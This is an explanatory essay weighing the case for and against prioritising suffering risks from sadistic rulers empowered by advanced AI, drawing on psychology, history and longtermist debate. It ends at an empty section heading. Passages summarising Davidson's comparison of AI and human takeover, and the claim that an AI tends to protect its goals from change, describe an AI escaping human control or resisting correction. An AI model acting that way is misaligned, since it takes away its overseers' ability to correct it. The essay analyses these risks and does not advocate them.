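# The skeptical case against giving heavy weight to suffering risks from malevolent rulers with advanced AI

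## What the dispute is about

Some researchers who study the long-term future worry that one person, or a small group, could come to rule the whole world with the help of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A ruler whose police, soldiers and officials were all obedient machines would have little reason to fear a mutiny or an election. The dispute is about how likely such a ruler would be to use that power to make other people suffer, and how much that possibility should worry anyone, given everything else that could go wrong with AI.

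In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) ask the reader to imagine Hitler or Stalin with an AI that did what he wanted, and with the technology to copy his mind into a computer so that he never had to die. Nobody could restrain him. Skeptics agree that this would be dreadful. They don't consider the danger a top priority, though, because they doubt that enough of the people who might gain such power would want to cause great suffering once they had nothing left to fear.

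### Suffering risks and outcomes worse than extinction

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all the suffering in Earth's history combined, including every atrocity, abuse and natural cause of pain. The paper cites published estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If a tiny fraction of such a population lived in misery, the total would far exceed all past suffering.

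Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses a slightly different test, suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", which measures the suffering against what the whole future could hold. A dictator who tortured ten thousand people to death would have committed a monstrous crime, but on either test the suffering would be too small in scale to count as an s-risk. The worry about AI-empowered rulers therefore depends on how much suffering they could cause as well as on their motives.

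Sotala and Gloor start with individual lives to explain why someone might rank such an outcome below extinction. They cite a study of hospital patients with severe illness, a majority of whom rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. The patients made these judgments in advance, and people may adapt to conditions they dread. But some people in countries that allow voluntary euthanasia do choose to die, which is harder to dismiss.

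Sotala and Gloor offer a deliberately crude way to add up the lives in a civilization, counting a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1 and a life that never happens as 0. Extinction leaves the future at 0, and a world with four billion happy people and six billion unhappy ones scores −2 billion. It matters whether the sum covers one moment or all of time, since a terrible century could come before a million good ones. The worst case in their scheme is that unhappy lives outnumber happy ones among everyone who will ever live, and a permanent tyranny is one way that could happen.

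Some people believe that no amount of happiness can make up for torture, and they may worry more about malevolent rulers as a result. On their view, a ruler who filled the galaxies with contented people but kept one prison planet where people were tortured would have done irreparable wrong. Classical utilitarians, who think equal amounts of happiness and suffering cancel out, might accept the prison planet if the rest were impossible without it. Two people can therefore agree on everything a ruler would do and still disagree about whether an empty universe would have been better.

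Sadistic rule is also only one possible cause of an s-risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk sorts s-risks by cause: suffering that an agent intends, suffering that is a side effect of pursuing another goal, and suffering that no agent brings about, such as that of wild animals on other planets. A skeptic about sadistic rulers can still worry a great deal about the other two kinds.

### Four kinds of ruler

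Discussions of evil dictators tend to group together people with quite different motives, and the arguments for and against worrying about them apply differently depending on the motive.

A sadist wants others to suffer for its own sake, or enjoys their suffering. Althaus and Baumann point to Hitler, who had men from the failed 1944 plot against him hanged with piano wire and had their deaths filmed. His minister Albert Speer said that Hitler loved the film and had it shown over and over. Even this is not a pure example of sadism, because the victims had tried to kill him and revenge might explain much of his cruelty.

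A callous ruler gives little or no weight to others' suffering but doesn't want it. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to slavery. Slaveholders inflicted suffering deliberately through corporal punishment, but they mostly allowed it because the people they held did not matter to them. A future ruler might likewise put vast numbers of digital minds (minds that exist as software) to work and never ask whether they were in pain.

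Then there is the ruler who hurts people for a purpose, such as labour, land, obedience or security. This is instrumental cruelty. A dictator who has a general shot for planning a coup may take no pleasure in it and would have much preferred a loyal general. The skeptical essay *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* explains much of what autocrats do along these lines: a ruler who depends on a small circle of supporters has to buy off cronies and crush rivals, whatever his own tastes. (CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what a person would want after thinking everything through.)

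A religious ruler might believe that a just universe contains a hell and, on finding that there is none, build one for people the ruler thinks deserve it. Readers raised cases like this in reply to the Putin essay. The Center on Long-Term Risk regards a wish for suffering in general, whoever the victims are, as rare among humans, but it notes that many people feel that those who break basic moral rules ought to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires.

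Some writers would count a believer in harsh punishment as a sadist. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* defines sadism as any intrinsic preference for more suffering, including suffering that the person considers deserved, whether or not it gives them pleasure. This broad definition is useful for listing every dangerous preference, but it makes it harder to estimate how rare sadism is, because a taste for cruelty and a belief in harsh punishment are probably not equally common. Under a narrower definition, the believer is a separate case.

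The skeptical case is strongest against the risk from a sadistic ruler. *Evil*, Baumeister's psychological study of why people commit cruel acts, looks for the roots of cruelty in egotism, revenge and idealism as well as in sadism. The more of history's cruelty the other motives explain, the less reason there is to expect a ruler who would still want suffering without them. This reasoning has little force against the risk from a callous ruler, who could cause suffering through indifference, without any unusual desire. The rarity of sadism is also little reassurance about the believer. Wealth and safety would remove many of the reasons for instrumental cruelty, provided that the ruler felt safe.

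### Dark traits come in degrees

Psychologists study the personalities of such people using four traits, called the dark tetrad: narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and sadism. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's importance, with a hunger for admiration. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends. Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of guilt with boldness and impulsive, antisocial behaviour.

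The "dark tetrad" traits are scales, like extraversion, and everybody falls somewhere on them. The tetrad is not a diagnosis, though American psychiatrists once considered one for sadism alone. *Sadism and Personality Disorders* recounts how "sadistic personality disorder" appeared in an appendix to their diagnostic manual in the late 1980s, as a candidate for later editions. Research since then has also studied milder forms of sadism. Some people, for example, enjoy watching others inflict pain in a brutal sport or a violent film but would never inflict any themselves.

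Althaus and Baumann reserve the word "malevolent" for people with very high levels of at least some of the four traits. They observe that plenty of people enjoy seeing a political opponent stumble, but only a few would take pleasure in seeing someone tortured. Any claim about how many sadists there are depends on the threshold chosen between those two cases, and the two sides of the dispute do not always use the same one.

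The four traits tend to occur together, but a person can have some without the others. *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy* summarises research linking all four to unprovoked aggression. In that research, only sadism independently predicts a willingness to work for the chance to hurt an innocent person, and only psychopathy predicts cheating when the risk is high. *Examining motivational profiles in the dark personality tetrad* notes that all four share callousness, meaning low empathy. A leader who scores high overall may therefore be vain and ruthless but have no particular wish for anyone to suffer. Evidence that narcissists or psychopaths do well in politics is not by itself evidence that sadists do.

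Psychologists also look for what the dark traits share. *The Dispositional Essence of Proactive Social Preferences* (Hilbig, 2022) describes this common core, the "dark factor", as a tendency to pursue one's own benefit while "disregarding, accepting, or malevolently provoking disutility for others", together with beliefs that justify doing so. Disutility here means whatever makes others worse off. The definition fits the four rulers fairly well. The callous ruler disregards the harm, the ruler with a purpose accepts it, the sadist provokes it, and the believer holds beliefs that justify it, though real people mix these. A University of Copenhagen summary of the same research, *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'*, gives provoking harm as the main feature of sadism and finds the justifying beliefs especially strong in narcissism, so a narcissistic ruler may sincerely believe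 that all his victims deserved what he did to them.

### The chain that has to hold

The argument also uses the idea of a person's reflected values, meaning what they would want after learning the facts and thinking at length. In the AI debate, this is called "coherent extrapolated volition". For example, a man who hates his neighbour over a theft that never happened would presumably stop hating him on reflection.

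For a sadistic ruler to bring about an s-risk, five things have to be true together:

1. Someone gains decisive control through advanced AI.
2. That person is sadistic.
3. The sadism survives both security and reflection.
4. The ruler acts on it at scale.
5. The result lasts.

Each link assumes that the earlier ones hold, so at the second link, the share of sadists in the general population matters less than their share among people able and eager to take that kind of power.

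The third link contains two tests, and a ruler might pass one and fail the other. Some cruelty would fade once nobody threatened the ruler, even before he reflected on anything. Other cruelty rests on false beliefs and might fade if he gave them up. Readers discussing *many individual cevs are probably quite bad*, a reply to the Putin essay, disagreed over whether Hitler's hatred was of this second kind. One argued that a Hitler who really took in the truth about Jews, and about what his hatred had brought him, would become a different man. Another answered that he might keep the hatred as a preference, because feeling superior to someone is pleasant. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* identifies malevolent traits and fanatical ideologies as the two things most likely to survive reflection. A ruler also might not reflect at all. A devout one might fix his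 present convictions in place so that he never lost his faith.

The fourth link depends on whether the ruler's desire for suffering is scope-sensitive, meaning that he wants a larger amount much more than a smaller one. Suppose he hates a man called Bob. The Putin essay points out that he can have Bob tortured forever on the old Earth while the rest of the universe flourishes. To produce an s-risk, he would have to want trillions of copies of Bob tortured, and want that much more than he wanted one tortured. Many ordinary desires, including most grudges, do not seem to be scope-sensitive, though one reader of the essay could easily imagine a person who would make the trillions of copies for the joke of having done the most evil thing possible.

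The last link is how long such a ruler's influence could last. Human tyrants die, and their successors often change course. In Althaus and Baumann's scenario, the ruler is immortal. AI might also keep successors from changing course. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that an AI which judges every plan by its current goals will tend to protect those goals from change, so the goals its first masters gave it could persist long after they are gone.

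The chain describes only a sadistic ruler. The risk from a callous ruler does not depend on the second and third links, so a skeptic who refuted them would not have addressed the risks to digital workers.

### What "heavy weight" means

Giving this risk heavy weight means treating it as a top priority when dividing limited money, effort and political attention among risks. A skeptic can reject that priority while granting that the risk exists and that the outcome would be about as bad as anything could be.

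Defenders of the priority do not usually claim that the outcome is likely. In its guide to s-risks, the Center on Long-Term Risk makes them a candidate for top priority on three premises: that people today can and should try to improve the very long-term future, that preventing intense suffering is among the most important ways to do so, and that the best way to prevent it is to avoid the worst cases. The Center concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, and bases its case on their severity and on how few people work on them. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* ends with a research agenda on sadism, but its default view is that it is very unlikely that any agent would ever create astronomical suffering out of sadism. Much of the dispute is over how unlikely the outcome is and what follows from that.

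A person can also accept most of the argument and still give the risk a middling rank for practical reasons. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social benefit, says in its profile *Risks from malevolent actors* that work on the problem could be among the best ways of improving the long-term future. But it ranks the problem below its top priorities because it knows of fewer good opportunities to work on it.

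The ranking matters most when reducing one danger increases the other. Suppose a country could make its AI work safer by slowing down, but doing so would let a rival autocrat build advanced AI first. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* argues that a bad ruler should be feared much less than a future with nothing of value, so racing to keep the autocrat out is a mistake if the race makes that future more likely. One reader replied that they expected a world in which Putin got human-level AI to be worse than extinction. Someone who believes that should be willing to take a good deal of risk to stop him.

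## The case for taking sadistic rule seriously

The case for worrying about sadistic rulers comes from several writers. Althaus and Baumann supply most of it, and others have added to it since, often in online discussions. Put together, it has five premises, which rest on different kinds of evidence:

1. Rulers with strong dark traits were behind some of the worst atrocities in history, and their personalities were part of the reason. (History)
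2. People with these traits are keener than most to get power, and they often succeed. (History and psychology)
3. Someone who used AI to seize the whole world would therefore probably be crueller than a person picked at random. (Psychology and conjecture)
4. Some such rulers would still want other people to suffer once nobody could threaten them. (Psychology, with a lot of guesswork)
5. AI would let a ruler like that cause suffering on an enormous scale and stay in power indefinitely. (Conjecture)

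If all five premises are true, there is some chance of a future worse than extinction, and proponents think even a small chance deserves attention. The evidence gets weaker further down the list. This is a problem for the argument because it needs the last two premises to get from an ordinary tyranny to an s-risk. The first two establish only that cruel people can become dictators, which skeptics don't deny.

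### Cruel men and great atrocities

Althaus and Baumann start with Hitler, Stalin and Mao. A ruler can kill millions of people out of fanaticism or indifference, so a death toll is weak evidence of sadism. They therefore look to biographies for signs of what these men enjoyed. According to the works they cite, Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch, and Mao enjoyed watching torture and imitating what the victims went through. Stalin might have made families watch to frighten everybody else, but Mao's enjoyment is harder to explain that way, if the biographers are right.

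The cruelty of these men may not have caused the atrocities. Althaus and Baumann raise this objection themselves, and suggest that political instability or an extremist ideology might matter more than any leader's character. They also point out that historians and journalists look harder for signs of a wicked personality in a man who has killed millions than in one who has done some good, so hindsight may explain part of the correlation.

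Althaus and Baumann have two replies. The first is that ideology and personality are compatible explanations. Studies link the dark traits to political extremism and support for political violence, so a cruel person may be more likely to take up a murderous ideology. The second is a comparison with milder autocrats. Juan Carlos I of Spain, Atatürk, Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius all came to power in fairly autocratic systems and, in Althaus and Baumann's view, enacted relatively beneficial policies. The system alone would not easily explain why these men behaved so differently from Stalin.

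The comparison is suggestive, but hindsight is a problem here too, because people judge Marcus Aurelius's character partly by how he ruled. The five men also governed very different countries in very different circumstances. A dictator's personality probably makes some difference to how many people he harms, but there are too few cases here to show how much.

### Who would seize the world

Cruel people can do little to affect the long-term future unless they gain power. Besides the three obvious cases, Althaus and Baumann list Saddam Hussein, Mussolini, Kim Il-sung, Kim Jong-il, Duvalier, Ceaușescu and Pol Pot as dictators with clearly elevated dark traits. This list can't show how often cruel people succeed, because it leaves out those who tried and failed. So they also cite research on business, military and political leaders, which suggests that people with dark traits might be overrepresented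 in top positions.

Their explanation is that narcissists and Machiavellians are often obsessed with power or fame, so they try harder to get it, and a talent for manipulation may help them. But the argument depends heavily on how strongly the climb to power selects for sadists in particular, which is a separate question.

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, applies the same reasoning to a takeover of the whole world. He asks whether it would be worse for an AI to seize control for itself or for a human to do so with AI's help. He first compares a random AI with a random human, and expects the AI to live up to human moral standards better than the human. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish when they could get away with it. Developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour, and they can monitor a system in training far more closely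 than society can monitor a person.

But anyone who took over the world would not be a random person, so Davidson compares the kind of AI that would seize power with the kind of human who would. An AI takeover would suggest that the developers had failed to make the AI safe, which is a reason to think worse of its values. He considers this only a moderate reason, because an AI might refuse to stay under human control and still have mostly decent aims. He worries that the selection effect could be very strong for humans. People vary enormously in how moral they are, and he expects that anyone who seized the world for himself and a small group would be self-obsessed and high in dark traits.

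Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a hundred is dangerously cruel, and that cruel people are ten times as likely as everyone else to attempt a takeover and succeed. Among 10,000 people, 100 are cruel and 9,900 are not. For every ten successful takeovers by the others, there would be about one by a cruel person. About one in eleven successful usurpers would therefore be cruel, which is still a minority but far more than the one in a hundred in the population.

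Davidson adds that humans are more likely than AIs to do "literally evil things due to sadism or revenge". An AI with alien values might use the galaxies for something nobody else cares about, but it would have no particular wish to hurt anyone. He leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover. By contrast, *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* prefers even a bad human's reflected values to inhuman ones.

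Davidson calls his piece a rough research note, and its discussion of sadism is the least developed part. He expects a takeover to select for the "dark triad", which is the dark tetrad without sadism. He also accepts that bad people often hurt others because it is useful to them. A world leader with advanced technology and abundant resources would have less reason to do so, and might behave better than they did while gaining power. Much of his ranking also depends on competence, because he thinks a human ruler would be more likely to make enormous mistakes, such as mishandling threats from other powers. Someone could therefore agree with his conclusion and still think that sadism contributes little to it.

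### Enjoying other people's fear

A ruler with wealth and nothing to fear would still have a motive to hurt people if he enjoyed their suffering. The Putin essay supposes that Putin loves adoration and respect, which his admirers can give him without suffering. Thane Ruthenis replied that this overlooks the pleasure plenty of people take in having others at their mercy. He thinks terrorizing someone gives them a kick that admiration doesn't. Others, he adds, enjoy having a despised group that it is acceptable to be cruel to, and their ideal world might include such a group for that purpose.

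Most of the evidence readers offered for this was personal. One described acquaintances who had won scholarships after interviews that selected for "leadership potential", and who relished crushing other people's wills and bragged about being "cold-blooded killers" in business and amateur sport. But relishing a rival's defeat is very different from wanting prisoners to torture. Another reader wondered whether a sadist only wants the feeling of power, and would be satisfied by a technology that produced it without a victim. Someone replied that most people probably wouldn't accept the substitute.

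Rulers may also become cruel through habit. One participant in the discussion of the Putin essay suggested that people who need to be ruthless for long enough may come to value ruthlessness, and would defend it even after they no longer needed it. If so, a skeptic who shows that a dictator's cruelty began as a means to an end also has to show that the dictator would give it up once he no longer needed it.

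Ruthenis, the reader who expected Putin with human-level AI to be worse than extinction, reaches this view partly by disputing how much good such a future would contain. The Putin essay describes a huge and mostly happy civilization, with the ruler's victims confined to a small part of it. Ruthenis replies that a very selfish man might not bother to create it. Such a ruler might instead store nearly all the resources he could reach to prolong his own life, and keep a small population around him who lived and died at his whim. Terror would then be about as widespread as happiness.

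This is a good objection to the essay's arithmetic, but the suffering it describes falls well short of an s-risk. Ruthenis also says he may be too cynical about how deep cruelty goes in human nature. He allows that such preferences might disappear on reflection in the overwhelming majority of people, and he thinks the struggle for power selects above all for callousness.

Sadistic rule leads to an s-risk only if the ruler wants more and more victims. One reader of the Putin essay argued that a person who truly enjoyed torture would find "beauty, depth, and richness" in it and would keep looking for new kinds, much as other people want new art. On this view, there is no reason to expect a taste for torture to be satisfied sooner than any other taste. Another reader argued that once Bob was in the greatest possible pain, the man who hates him would be furious that Bob couldn't suffer more,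 and that the only way left to hurt Bob further would be to copy him.

Habryka, who wrote the essay, answered that hatred like this looks like a dysfunctional loop that few people would endorse after thinking about it. He agreed that his argument becomes "much trickier" if a ruler actively likes torture for its own sake, but said such people are extremely rare. So the two sides are closer on scale than they first appear, since even the skeptic would be worried by a ruler who really had this taste and kept it on reflection.

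### When nobody can refuse

Another argument for concern rests on how much power a ruler has and doesn't require the ruler to be a sadist. In a debate about who should control superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, one participant argued that history has had many rulers whose subjects were nearly powerless, and that the subjects usually fared worse when the ruler's power was more absolute and less accountable. The same ruler could even treat two peoples quite differently, as King Leopold II did with the Belgians and the Congolese.

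India is another example. Under British rule, repeated famines killed millions of people, and the participant credits independence with ending them. This is an argument about accountability, since a government that has to answer to hungry people has a reason to feed them. It is evidence of the harm neglect can do, but it doesn't show that anybody in London wanted Indians to starve.

An AI-empowered ruler would be less accountable than any colonial governor. He wouldn't need his subjects' labour, so he would have less reason to exploit them but also less reason to keep them alive and well. Even if he meant to be generous, he could impose his religion or ideology on everybody, and they couldn't refuse. He might prefer AI advisers that agreed with everything he said. The history gives good reason to fear such a ruler, but mostly because of callousness and fanaticism. It bears less directly on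 sadism, in that a ruler who does want to hurt people has no one to stop him once accountability disappears.

Althaus and Baumann also describe how a malevolent person could do great damage without ruling everything. Such people take more risks, so one who ran an AI project might ignore warning signs and release a system that nobody could control. They are probably more willing to make threats and less interested in a peaceful bargain, which makes conflicts more likely to escalate. An AI system that picked up its owner's habits might keep making threats on his behalf.

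Malevolent leaders could also affect the future before advanced AI exists. Althaus and Baumann suggest that Stalin and Mao did lasting damage to international cooperation, and that without them there might be less danger of an AI arms race today. They admit this is very speculative. The Second World War also led to the founding of the United Nations, and nobody knows what would have happened without the war.

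### How likely its supporters think it is

Few of these writers give numbers, and those who do are guessing. The boldest estimate comes from a reply to the Putin essay posted in May 2026. The writer sets aside harm done for strategic reasons and gives "a very rough estimate" that between 5% (about 400 million people) and 50% of humanity would still hurt others if they had godlike powers and felt perfectly secure, with a higher share among the powerful.

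A commenter objected that this lumps together very different wishes. Plenty of people might want revenge on a few enemies in an otherwise pleasant universe, but fewer would want large-scale suffering after thinking it over. The commenter put this second group below 5%. The objection seems right, and it matters because only the second group could cause an s-risk.

Another commenter, who was more optimistic about human nature, guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy when they are under no pressure. Because psychopaths seek and gain power, the commenter estimated that if somebody gained supreme power, the chance of it being such a person would be about 10%. That is still alarming from someone who expects most people to rule well.

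These are estimates of what people are like, and the chance of the outcome itself has to be lower. If we combine the 10% figure with a one-in-five chance that anybody gains total control, a one-in-five chance that a sadistic ruler acts on a vast scale, and a one-in-five chance that the result lasts, we get 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0008, or about 1 in 1,250. The one-in-five chances are only illustrative, and somebody else could easily get an answer a hundred times smaller. But the calculation shows why those who worry about sadistic rulers can think cruelty is fairly common among powerful people and still regard the worst outcome as improbable.

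One estimate of the outcome is higher, at perhaps more than 1%, but it includes religious and political fanatics as well as sadists, and they need to control only a substantial part of the universe. The same writer had run a pilot survey in which 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that, if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish sinners. Agreeing with a survey question is easy, and many of those people might be horrified if they had to run such a hell. Still, the wish to see sinners punished is evidently not confined to a few disturbed people.

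Better evidence would be hard to get, because cruel people can hide their cruelty. Althaus and Baumann note that psychologists mostly measure dark traits with interviews and questionnaires, and a clever person can lie in both. Official diagnoses don't help much, because they tend to go to people who have committed crimes or have other severe problems. One widely used checklist for psychopathy has 20 items in two groups. The first covers traits such as cruelty, manipulativeness and a lack of guilt, and the second covers impulsiveness, sudden anger and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think a person who scores high on the first group and low on the second is probably more dangerous than one who scores high on both, and is also less likely to end up in a psychologist's study.

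A leader who seems kind might be good at pretending, so it is unsafe to conclude that few sadists hold high office just because nobody has identified them. The same possibility makes the concern hard to refute. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence that malevolent leaders increase broad dangers such as war and extremism "fairly weak", and say they are only somewhat confident in the connection. 80,000 Hours is unsure how large the problem is compared with others, and knows of very little work on it.

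Althaus and Baumann propose fairly modest measures given how terrible the outcome they fear would be. They want more research on malevolence and tests for it that a clever liar couldn't cheat, which could help keep dangerous people from leading governments or powerful companies. Even someone who considered an eternal sadistic dictatorship absurdly unlikely might want these measures to reduce the chance of another Stalin.

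## The case for giving it little weight

Skeptics doubt that many rulers, even cruel ones, have a lasting wish for other people to suffer.

### Why people do good and bad things

The philosopher William MacAskill makes the most general version of the argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), his defence of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. He thinks people sometimes do good things simply because they are good, but "rarely produce bad things just because they are bad", as Persson and Savulescu quote him in *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024). For example, a donor to famine relief wants hungry people to eat, but a company that poisons a river usually wants to save money on waste disposal and would avoid the harm if it could save as much another way.

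MacAskill thinks most of the people behind the worst crimes in history had goals other than causing suffering, and that even those who committed sadistic acts may have done so partly to keep power or signal their status.

He then applies the asymmetry to the far future. A universe full of happy people is easy to explain, because somebody would have wanted it, but a universe full of misery is harder to explain, because people who create dystopias are usually aiming at something else. He concludes that the best kind of future, a "eutopia", is much more likely than its opposite. But he also thinks the worst experiences are much worse than the best ones are good, which "gives grounds for pessimism". If the worst future were ten times as bad as the best one is good, eutopia would have to be ten times as likely for the two to balance.

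The asymmetry is weaker evidence about sadistic rulers than it seems. A ruler who tortures prisoners for fun is seeking his own pleasure, not doing bad for its own sake, so MacAskill's claim could be true even if half of all rulers were like this. To be reassured, we would also need to know that few people enjoy torturing others, which is a question for psychology.

Persson and Savulescu accept the asymmetry, and even allow that people may never do bad things simply because they are bad. They still reject MacAskill's optimism, because harming is easier than helping. Anyone with a car in a crowded city could kill many people today, but hardly anyone could save as many. Bodies and ecosystems need many parts to work together, so damage to one part can ruin the whole. People who favour themselves and their families can therefore do enormous harm to strangers by mistake or for fairly small benefits.

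This is a good reply to optimism about the future in general, but it doesn't make a sadistic ruler any more likely. If anything, it suggests that someone who fears misery on a vast scale should think more about selfishness and carelessness.

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research group Forethought, MacAskill (2025) says that people should take s-risks seriously and that they might be the top priority, depending on one's values. He estimates that bad things like suffering should get about four to ten times as much weight as good things like happiness. He still leans towards making good futures better over reducing s-risks, partly because he expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, and partly because practical ways of reducing s-risks are hard to find. He is "far from certain" about this ranking.

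He also lists preventing the concentration of power as a promising thing to work on. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, argues that if only a few people have power, it is less likely that any of them will hold the right moral views. This gives him a reason to want to prevent dictatorship even if he doubts that a dictator would be cruel enough to build a hell.

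Moorhouse and MacAskill are less hopeful than the surprising number of people who read their drafts and thought that even a global dictator would, in good conditions, work out what was truly valuable and pursue it. One argument for the hopeful view is that a ruler who had every comfort would run out of selfish wants and spend the rest of his wealth on other people. They answer that some selfish wants don't run out, since he might want ever more galaxies to own or shrines to himself. They estimate that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth but give away only about $50 billion, or about 6% of that.

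Such a ruler would waste most of the universe without necessarily hurting anyone. In 2022, MacAskill thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. He now estimates 5% to 10%.

### Competence and exaggerated enemies

In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka accepts that leaders of autocracies are worse than average, but thinks that reaching the top selects much more strongly for competence than for evil.

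Habryka puts this in terms of "bits" of selection. One bit chooses between two equal halves of a population, so picking one ruler out of 100 million people takes about 27 bits. He guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil. Picking someone from the worst tenth of the population takes only about 3.3 bits, which would leave more than 23 for competence, luck and everything else.

This argument works only if competence and evil are separate traits. One reader objected that they often aren't in a struggle for power. Getting to the top means stopping rivals from organising, and Stalin prevented a coup by being paranoid, so a struggle that rewards this skill also rewards paranoia. The objection seems right about paranoia and ruthlessness, but it is less clear that enjoying a rival's pain helps anyone defeat him.

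Habryka also thinks that powerful positions are too competitive for people with badly damaged minds, such as someone so consumed by hatred that he can think of nothing else. A reader answered that such a person might control himself while gaining power and stop once he felt safe.

Habryka's other main argument is that people exaggerate how evil their enemies are. He says people far too often think that foreign leaders are evil and their own are just, and tend to assume that someone who is bad in one way is bad in every way, which he calls a "devils horns effect". He compares this to true-crime podcasts, which he thinks are notorious for overstating how depraved criminals were. When he looks into reports of leaders who love torture, he says, they almost always turn out to come from propaganda.

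The essay doesn't work through any examples of this, so it is hard to know how often Habryka is right. The point is still a useful warning about the biographical evidence on Stalin and Mao, some of which may come from people with good reasons to hate them. But a man can be very cruel even if his enemies exaggerate his cruelty. One reader who shared Habryka's suspicion of atrocity stories nevertheless named Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, as an extreme case of a leader whose values might be bad even after reflection. Beria made a bid for power after Stalin died.

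Habryka is also suspicious of research on the psychology of evil. Whenever he has looked into the evidence that some people intrinsically like hurting others, he has found it disappointing, and he suspects that researchers want to find people who are simply evil. He thinks psychopathy is probably a matter of degree, like most things in biology. Readers replied that some people would still be at the extreme. One gave the example of criminals who extort children online, push them into harming themselves and tell each other how much they enjoy it. Another said that concern for others ranges from compassion through indifference to a wish to do harm, in which case differences of degree are no reason for optimism.

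Habryka also addresses the worry about callous rulers, which most arguments about sadism don't cover. Suppose a ruler wants meat and doesn't care about cows. The most efficient way to produce it is probably to grow fat and muscle without a whole animal, so nothing would suffer. Habryka expects that digital workers wouldn't suffer either. Animals probably suffer because suffering helped their ancestors survive, and a mind designed from scratch for one task wouldn't need the same mechanisms. Even if suffering were useful, a ruler would need to care only slightly to spend resources on avoiding it.

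Nobody knows whether the most efficient minds would be unable to suffer, and some rulers might want things that efficiency doesn't improve. One reader imagined a ruler who loved authentic natural landscapes and filled planets with wild animals, indifferent to how much they suffered. Authentic landscapes would include that suffering, so he would prevent it only if he cared enough about the animals to accept less authentic ones.

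### Slightly worse than average

Another skeptic made a more general argument in mid-2026, in the debate about who should control superintelligent AI: powerful people have only a modestly worse temperament than everybody else. In this writer's view, they usually care for their children and pets, try to do some charitable work, and put their energy into beating rivals, and they rarely torment individuals.

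The argument requires only that a ruler wish to help people slightly more than to hurt them. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence could make all his subjects richer than kings just by telling it to, and he would hardly notice the cost. In an ordinary dictatorship, a man with that little kindness would probably keep the money. The writer also expects secure power to improve a ruler's character over time, which is a more contested claim.

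A ruler may not feel the same way about everyone, though. He might be mildly kind to nine people in ten and hate the tenth. In total, his wishes to help would outweigh his wishes to hurt, and most of his subjects would live well, but the people he hated could still suffer.

### How the premises fit together

If we combine these arguments with the ones skeptics draw from history, the case has six premises:

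1. Sadism is rare among elites.
2. Rulers' cruelty is mostly instrumental.
3. Abundance would remove the reasons for instrumental cruelty.
4. The most murderous regimes ended fairly soon.
5. Rulers depend on coalitions of supporters, who restrain them.
6. Elites gave up legal cruelty, such as torture ordered by courts.

A skeptic needs only one of these six premises to be true, because a sadistic ruler produces an s-risk only if several conditions all hold. If hardly any powerful people were sadists, for instance, it wouldn't matter much how long a sadist's regime could last. But some of the premises depend on each other, so together they support the skeptic's case less than six independent arguments would.

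The claims that sadism is rare among rulers and that their cruelty is mostly instrumental rest on much of the same evidence. Evidence that Stalin had an official tortured only to frighten the others would support both claims, and evidence that he enjoyed it would weaken both somewhat. But the first claim is about the number of rulers and the second is about the amount of harm, so the first can be true even if the second is false. If one ruler in fifty was a sadist, and he hurt more people for pleasure than the other forty-nine hurt for any reason, sadism would be rare among rulers but most of their cruelty would not be instrumental.

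The premise about abundance helps the skeptical case only to the extent that cruelty is a means to some other end, and abundance might not end even that kind of cruelty. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals, and Bob, who does. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her what she wants, and she may carry out the threat if he refuses. This would still work if both were extremely rich, as long as Bob had something she wanted. A single ruler of the world would have no rivals to threaten, so this danger is greater when several people control advanced AI.

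Short-lived regimes and restraining coalitions also tend to occur together, because both depend heavily on the ruler being vulnerable to other people. Soldiers can refuse orders, ministers can plot and foreign armies can invade. Suppose a skeptic thinks a coalition has an even chance of stopping a sadistic ruler and, if it fails, his regime has an even chance of soon collapsing. That would seem to cut the risk to a quarter. But if obedient machines replaced the soldiers and ministers, and no foreign armies were left, both protections would disappear at the same time and the risk would return to its original level.

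Skeptics also make two arguments about coalitions that are hard to combine. Habryka blames much of an autocrat's ruthlessness on his need to keep his supporters, so an autocrat who no longer needed them would behave better. In the historical argument, the same supporters restrain him, so he might behave worse without them. Both effects could be real, since supporters might want a rival shot but refuse to tolerate a ruler who tortured their own families. Still, a skeptic who relies on both arguments has to work out which effect is larger.

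The end of legal cruelty is a more independent line of evidence, because the evidence for it comes mostly from laws and courts and much less from the lives of tyrants. If elites gave up torture because they came to find it repugnant, that is evidence about their values, but if they did so because they found a better way to get convictions, that suggests torture had been a means to that end all along.

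Habryka and the writer who thinks rulers are slightly worse than average are both discussing someone whose power is already secure and who has a loyal AI to advise him. The historical premises are about rulers who never had that security. They may help show that a sadist would struggle to gain complete control, or would have to restrain himself while he still needed other people. But to argue about what a sadist would do after gaining complete control, the skeptic has to rely mainly on claims about what the sadist would want.

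### The skeptics' own numbers

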